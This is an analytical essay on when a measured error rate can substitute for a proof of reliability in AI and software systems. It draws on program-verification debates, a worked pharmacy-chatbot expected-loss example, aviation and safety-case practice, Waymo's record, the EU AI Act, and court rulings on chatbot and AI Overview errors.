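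InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a similar problem in a test of six ways to make a data-processing system more reliable. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and didn't recover accuracy. Withholding records can still be useful, but the accuracy figure alone may not show the drawbacks. For example, suppose a model reads 900 of 1,000 invoices correctly. With voting, the system reads each invoice several times and sets aside the 120 on which the readings disagree. Of the remaining 880, 860 are correct. Accuracy rises from 90 to about 98 percent, but the company has 40 fewer correct records, and someone has to read the 120 invoices that were set aside.

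InfoQ recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy, and replacing the model with a fixed lookup wherever possible. For instance, the invoice company could take a supplier's currency from its own records instead of having the model read it three times. Withholding works better for a batch of separate invoices than for a long chain of steps. If one invoice is doubtful, the company can still process the others. But if step 40 of a 100-step task is doubtful and later steps depend on it, the agent has to wait until someone resolves it.

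## Decide whether a measured rate can replace a guarantee

A company that can't prove that its system obeys a rule has to decide whether a measured error rate is good enough. That depends mostly on how much harm an error can do. A short test can show that minor errors are rare enough, but if one error can kill somebody, the highest tolerable rate may be too low to measure. The two options also differ less than they seem to, because anyone who relies on a proof about a real machine relies on past experience too.

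### What a proof establishes

Computer scientists argued about this long before chatbots. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979) pointed out that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, used the theorem in their own work and found no mistake. A proof about a program is usually so long and dull that nobody does any of this. Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to develop each program together with its proof, dismissed the article as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages".

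Much of the objection no longer applies, because proof checkers can verify a proof without anyone having to read it. But people trust a checker partly because many others have used it without finding a serious fault.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer made a more basic objection, similar to the one Dickson later made to guaranteed safe AI. A proof can show that an algorithm adds 2 and 3 to get 5, but only experience with chips can show that a particular chip will do the same.

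Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that Fetzer had misrepresented their work, because they had never claimed that a proof could guarantee what a physical machine would do. The logician Jon Barwise observed that the same gap between a mathematical model and the physical thing exists throughout applied mathematics. An engineer's calculations about a bridge describe a model of the bridge, and nobody treats that as a reason to stop doing them.

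I think both sides were right about something, and the practical question is how often proved software fails. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) fed randomly generated programs to compilers and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof. After about six years of computing time, they had found no wrong translations by the parts of CompCert that the proof covers, though they had found a few bugs elsewhere in it. This is impressive evidence for verification, and it is itself a measured track record.

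Amer and colleagues similarly distinguish between establishing a guarantee under stated assumptions and justifying reliance on it in a particular application. Even if the pharmacy has a proof about its guard, a pharmacist still has to check the table of doses.

### What a track record establishes

In *Grounds for Trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) ask why scientists may believe the output of a computer simulation when nobody can follow all its steps. They answer with a version of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust thermometers on this basis without knowing how they work.

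Durán and Formanek accept a history of successes as only one of several grounds for calling a simulation reliable. They also consider whether people have tested the program against known solutions and real data, whether its results hold when its assumptions change slightly, and what experts know about the subject. A climate simulation does well by these standards because it builds on established physics. A chatbot has no comparable theory behind its answers, so the case for its reliability depends more on its record.

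The difficulty is deciding which error rate applies to a particular answer. Suppose a parent asks the pharmacy's chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a two-year-old. In the earlier example, the chatbot failed once in about 9,000 questions overall but once in 100 questions about children's doses. The answer belongs to both classes, and also to the class of answers about ibuprofen for two-year-olds, which may have a third error rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

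The narrowest class of questions contains the fewest trials, so it may be too small to give a useful error rate. A test of 30,000 questions might include 300 about children's doses and only three about ibuprofen for two-year-olds. Three correct answers rule out only error rates above 63 percent. Testers can't choose the right class by formula, so they need some knowledge of the subject. A sensible approach is to separate questions wherever they expect different error rates, then collect more trials in the groups where errors are dangerous.

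A record also isn't reliable evidence of how a system will perform when conditions differ in a way that matters. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, used navigation software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the 16 bits the software had reserved for it. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. More successful Ariane 4 launches wouldn't have made the software safer on Ariane 5, because none of them would have reached those speeds so early.

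### Multiply the error rate by the cost

The simplest decision rule compares the value of an answer with the expected loss from errors. If an answer is worth v dollars, an error costs c dollars and the error rate is p, the system is worth using only if

v > p × c.

A cautious company sets p at the highest error rate consistent with its evidence. If people are trying to cause failures, p also has to reflect how often they succeed.

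Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives a million answers a day, and each one saves the company 2 cents in staff time. One answer in 1,000 gives the wrong opening hours, and the company sends the customer a $5 voucher. One in a million recommends a fatal dose, which costs $10 million. (US government agencies use values of roughly this size for preventing one death.)

| | Wrong opening hours | Fatal dose |
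|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Cost of one error | $5 | $10 million |
| Expected errors per day | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected loss per day | $5,000 | $10 million |
| Expected loss per answer | half a cent | $10 |
| Highest error rate worth accepting | 1 in 250 | 1 in 500 million |
| Clean trials needed to show that rate | about 750 | about 1.5 billion |

The chatbot saves $20,000 a day, so the company can easily afford the vouchers. The fatal doses are a thousand times rarer than the wrong opening hours, but they cost 500 times as much as the chatbot saves.

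Measurement can settle the first case. If the company checks 10,000 independent answers and finds 10 with the wrong hours, it can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 17 in 10,000. The expected loss is then at most 0.85 cents per answer. Even if the test questions were unrepresentative and the true rate was twice that limit, the chatbot would still be worth using. At a million answers a day, the chatbot produces 10,000 answers in under 15 minutes.

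The company learns almost nothing useful about fatal doses from the same test. With no fatal doses in 10,000 answers, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean an expected loss of $3,000 per answer. Showing that the rate is below one in 500 million would take four years of traffic without a fatal dose. Offline tests would be faster, but finding 1.5 billion independent, realistic questions would be very hard. A test can still show that the chatbot is too dangerous. If the rate is one in a million, 10 million trials will probably turn up several fatal doses.

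So the company has to change the product. It could take every dose from the table and have a guard block anything higher. The company can prove that the guard works, and two pharmacists can check the 500 table entries in a few days. The table could still contain a mistake, but people can now inspect each of the few things that could go wrong.

Expected loss omits two reasons to be stricter about rare, terrible errors. A small pharmacy could go bankrupt after one $10 million claim even if the average looked favourable. The formula also weighs the company's 2 cents against the customer's life, though the customer never agreed to that trade.

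### Aircraft, safety cases and driverless cars

Aviation regulators also set stricter limits on failures with worse consequences. Under US and European guidance for airliners, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For a failure that significantly reduces safety margins without such severe results, the limit is once in 100,000 flight hours.

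The billion comes from a rough calculation. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so they allowed each one at most once in a billion hours.

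Engineers check this by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating how often several would fail together, rather than by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Software doesn't wear out like a part, so DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, doesn't require a failure probability. It requires more thorough development and testing where a fault would do more harm. Airliners therefore fly with software that has neither a complete proof nor a measured failure rate of one in a billion. LeCun is right that aviation became safe without proofs, but it didn't rely on counting failures either.

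In some industries, a company must combine its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after 167 people died in the Piper Alpha fire in 1988. The pharmacy's safety case might use a proof for the guard, a measured rate for opening hours and a pharmacist's signature for the table. It would also have to explain why these three together leave no danger uncovered.

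A safety case can fail if its writers start by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because 30 years of successful flying had led the people involved to assume the plane was "safe anyway", which discouraged them from looking for problems.

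Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI in *Safety Cases*. A developer could argue that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it could cause one. The first argument is often the easiest to support, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

Waymo's driverless cars have a strong safety record but no proof of safety. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough for a meaningful comparison over that distance, but deaths are much rarer. At the national rate that the RAND researchers used, 270 million miles of human driving would have resulted in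 about three deaths, which is too few for a precise comparison.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so its injury statistics wouldn't include the incident. The company had opened freeway rides to the public only a year earlier, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets, and very few can have involved a closed freeway.

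The ban is consistent with the record. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where the evidence is strongest, but stopped carrying passengers without a driver in a setting where a rare mistake could be much more serious. This seems like a reasonable way for a regulator to use a track record, although the ban came only after the cars had made the mistake.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act accepts probabilities and doesn't require a proof that a system is reliable. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but the Act doesn't set a number for that level. Developers have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions and test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they chose beforehand.

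These duties don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards before the duties begin. Those standards matter a lot because "appropriate" is a vague target for a developer. A system that screens job applications will generally count as high-risk, but an ordinary shop chatbot probably won't.

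Courts have meanwhile ruled on individual false answers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that they could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, heard by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Rivers (2024), who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

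If the law requires reasonable care, careful testing could help a company defend itself. Air Canada offered no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal had no error rate to consider.

In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia over ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reasoning that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake, since otherwise nobody could operate a language model without being liable for every error, however much care they took. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* adds that the court found OpenAI had taken reasonable care through its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce hallucinations and its repeated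 warnings to users.

The case is weak support for a general rule, because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and Walters admitted suffering no actual damage. Goldman also notes that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects warnings to offer less protection as people trust AI more. If so, a lower error rate would make each remaining error more believable and perhaps more expensive for developers. Other American cases are continuing. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to end a suit over false statements by its AI.

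Google lost a German court case over an AI Overview, the summary it shows above search results, and its average accuracy did not help. In January 2026, a search for the online bookshop Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and connected the shop's owners with companies they had nothing to do with. None of the linked pages made that connection. On May 28, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), held that the overview was Google's own statement and issued an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

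Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the chance to check a statement doesn't normally remove liability for it, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to read all the links anyway. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026), a Reuters report, confirmed the ruling and Google's plan to appeal. Google told Reuters that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but the injunction concerns particular false statements about two publishers, and correct answers about other people don't help them.

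The law in Germany isn't settled. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich decision as part of a trend, along with rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision of June 1 that refused to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, which may explain some of the difference. The Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice.

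A low error rate is useful evidence for a developer when a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. It does little against an order to stop repeating a false claim, because even one repetition would break the order. Google could obey such an order by using a program to block every overview that names the publishers, but this would also block true statements about them.

### Three questions for a vendor

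Suppose a vendor tells the pharmacy that its chatbot is "99.99 percent safe, with guaranteed guardrails and a pharmacist in the loop". Amer and colleagues suggest three questions for anyone proposing a system or a restriction, and each exposes a different weakness in this claim.

The pharmacy first asks exactly what the vendor is assuring, and which parts are proved, measured or only expected. "99.99 percent safe" could mean one unsafe answer in 10,000 ordinary questions or in 10,000 hostile attempts. "Guaranteed" might refer only to a list of banned words. The pharmacy could act on a more specific answer, even if it sounded less impressive. For example, the vendor could say that the guard provably blocks any dose it recognises that is above the table's maximum, that 30,000 independent questions about adults' doses produced no errors, and that nobody has tested the chatbot on children's doses.

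The restriction might also cause harm. A guard that blocks every reply containing a dose would prevent overdoses caused by the chatbot, but it would also leave a parent with a feverish child without an answer. For example, if the chatbot refuses 5 percent of a million questions a day, that is 50,000 refusals. If one in 10,000 of those customers comes to harm for lack of an answer, that is five people a day. These numbers are invented, and Amer and colleagues say they haven't shown that any particular filter causes such harm. They argue that a vendor can't assume refusals are harmless, so the expected-loss calculation should include the harm they might cause.

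Finally, they ask who can question and repair the system. The people responsible need enough information, time and authority to change the rules or suspend the product, and an approval button doesn't provide these. If the guard flags 1 percent of a million answers, one pharmacist reviewing them over eight hours has less than three seconds for each. The review would be worthless, even though the vendor could truthfully say that a human reviews every flagged answer.

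The Munich publishers' experience shows why complaints matter too. According to LG München I, their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, learned that the company couldn't process complaints sent to that address, and then used its online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The court thought Google could have seen that the connection wasn't there by comparing the overview with the pages it was based on.

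### Where each opening position holds

Carchidi wants companies to hold AI products back until they work reliably without regular human oversight, while LeCun expects them to become safe through gradual improvement. For opening hours, gradual improvement is enough because errors do little harm and are easy to notice, and the company can correct them for everybody at once.

Carchidi's demand is much more reasonable for fatal doses, because the company would be learning from deaths. Meeting it doesn't require a perfect language model, since the table and the guard can do the critical part. Similarly, a company whose coding agent might delete customers' files has little excuse for accepting even a low rate of deletions, because a monitor can stop every one.

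Carchidi's standard also depends on what the company advertises, which makes it more workable than a demand for perfection. A company selling a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours has a fairly clear set of questions to test, but there is no such set for a general-purpose assistant. Carchidi thinks "general-purpose" should mean that a system performs any task it is given at an expected level, and no current evidence could show this for every task people might think of.

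Carchidi similarly doubts that a car should be called autonomous if it drives well in familiar situations but needs human help in unfamiliar ones. Waymo's record is good enough to meet this objection on city streets, if the aim is to cause fewer injuries than human drivers do, but it was not good enough on closed freeways. Calling the cars "autonomous" or "not autonomous" hides that difference, so a regulator can do better by approving each setting separately.

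Requests for help with chemical weapons are harder for both positions. No guard can exactly separate harmful explanations from legitimate chemistry, so requiring proof would mean blocking much useful science or not releasing the model. Gradual improvement isn't very reassuring either, because attackers look for whatever the last update missed, and one success could cost far more than $10 million. A developer can limit access, watch for repeated attempts and keep dangerous material out of the training data. If the expected loss is still too high after that, a good average error rate doesn't justify releasing the capability.
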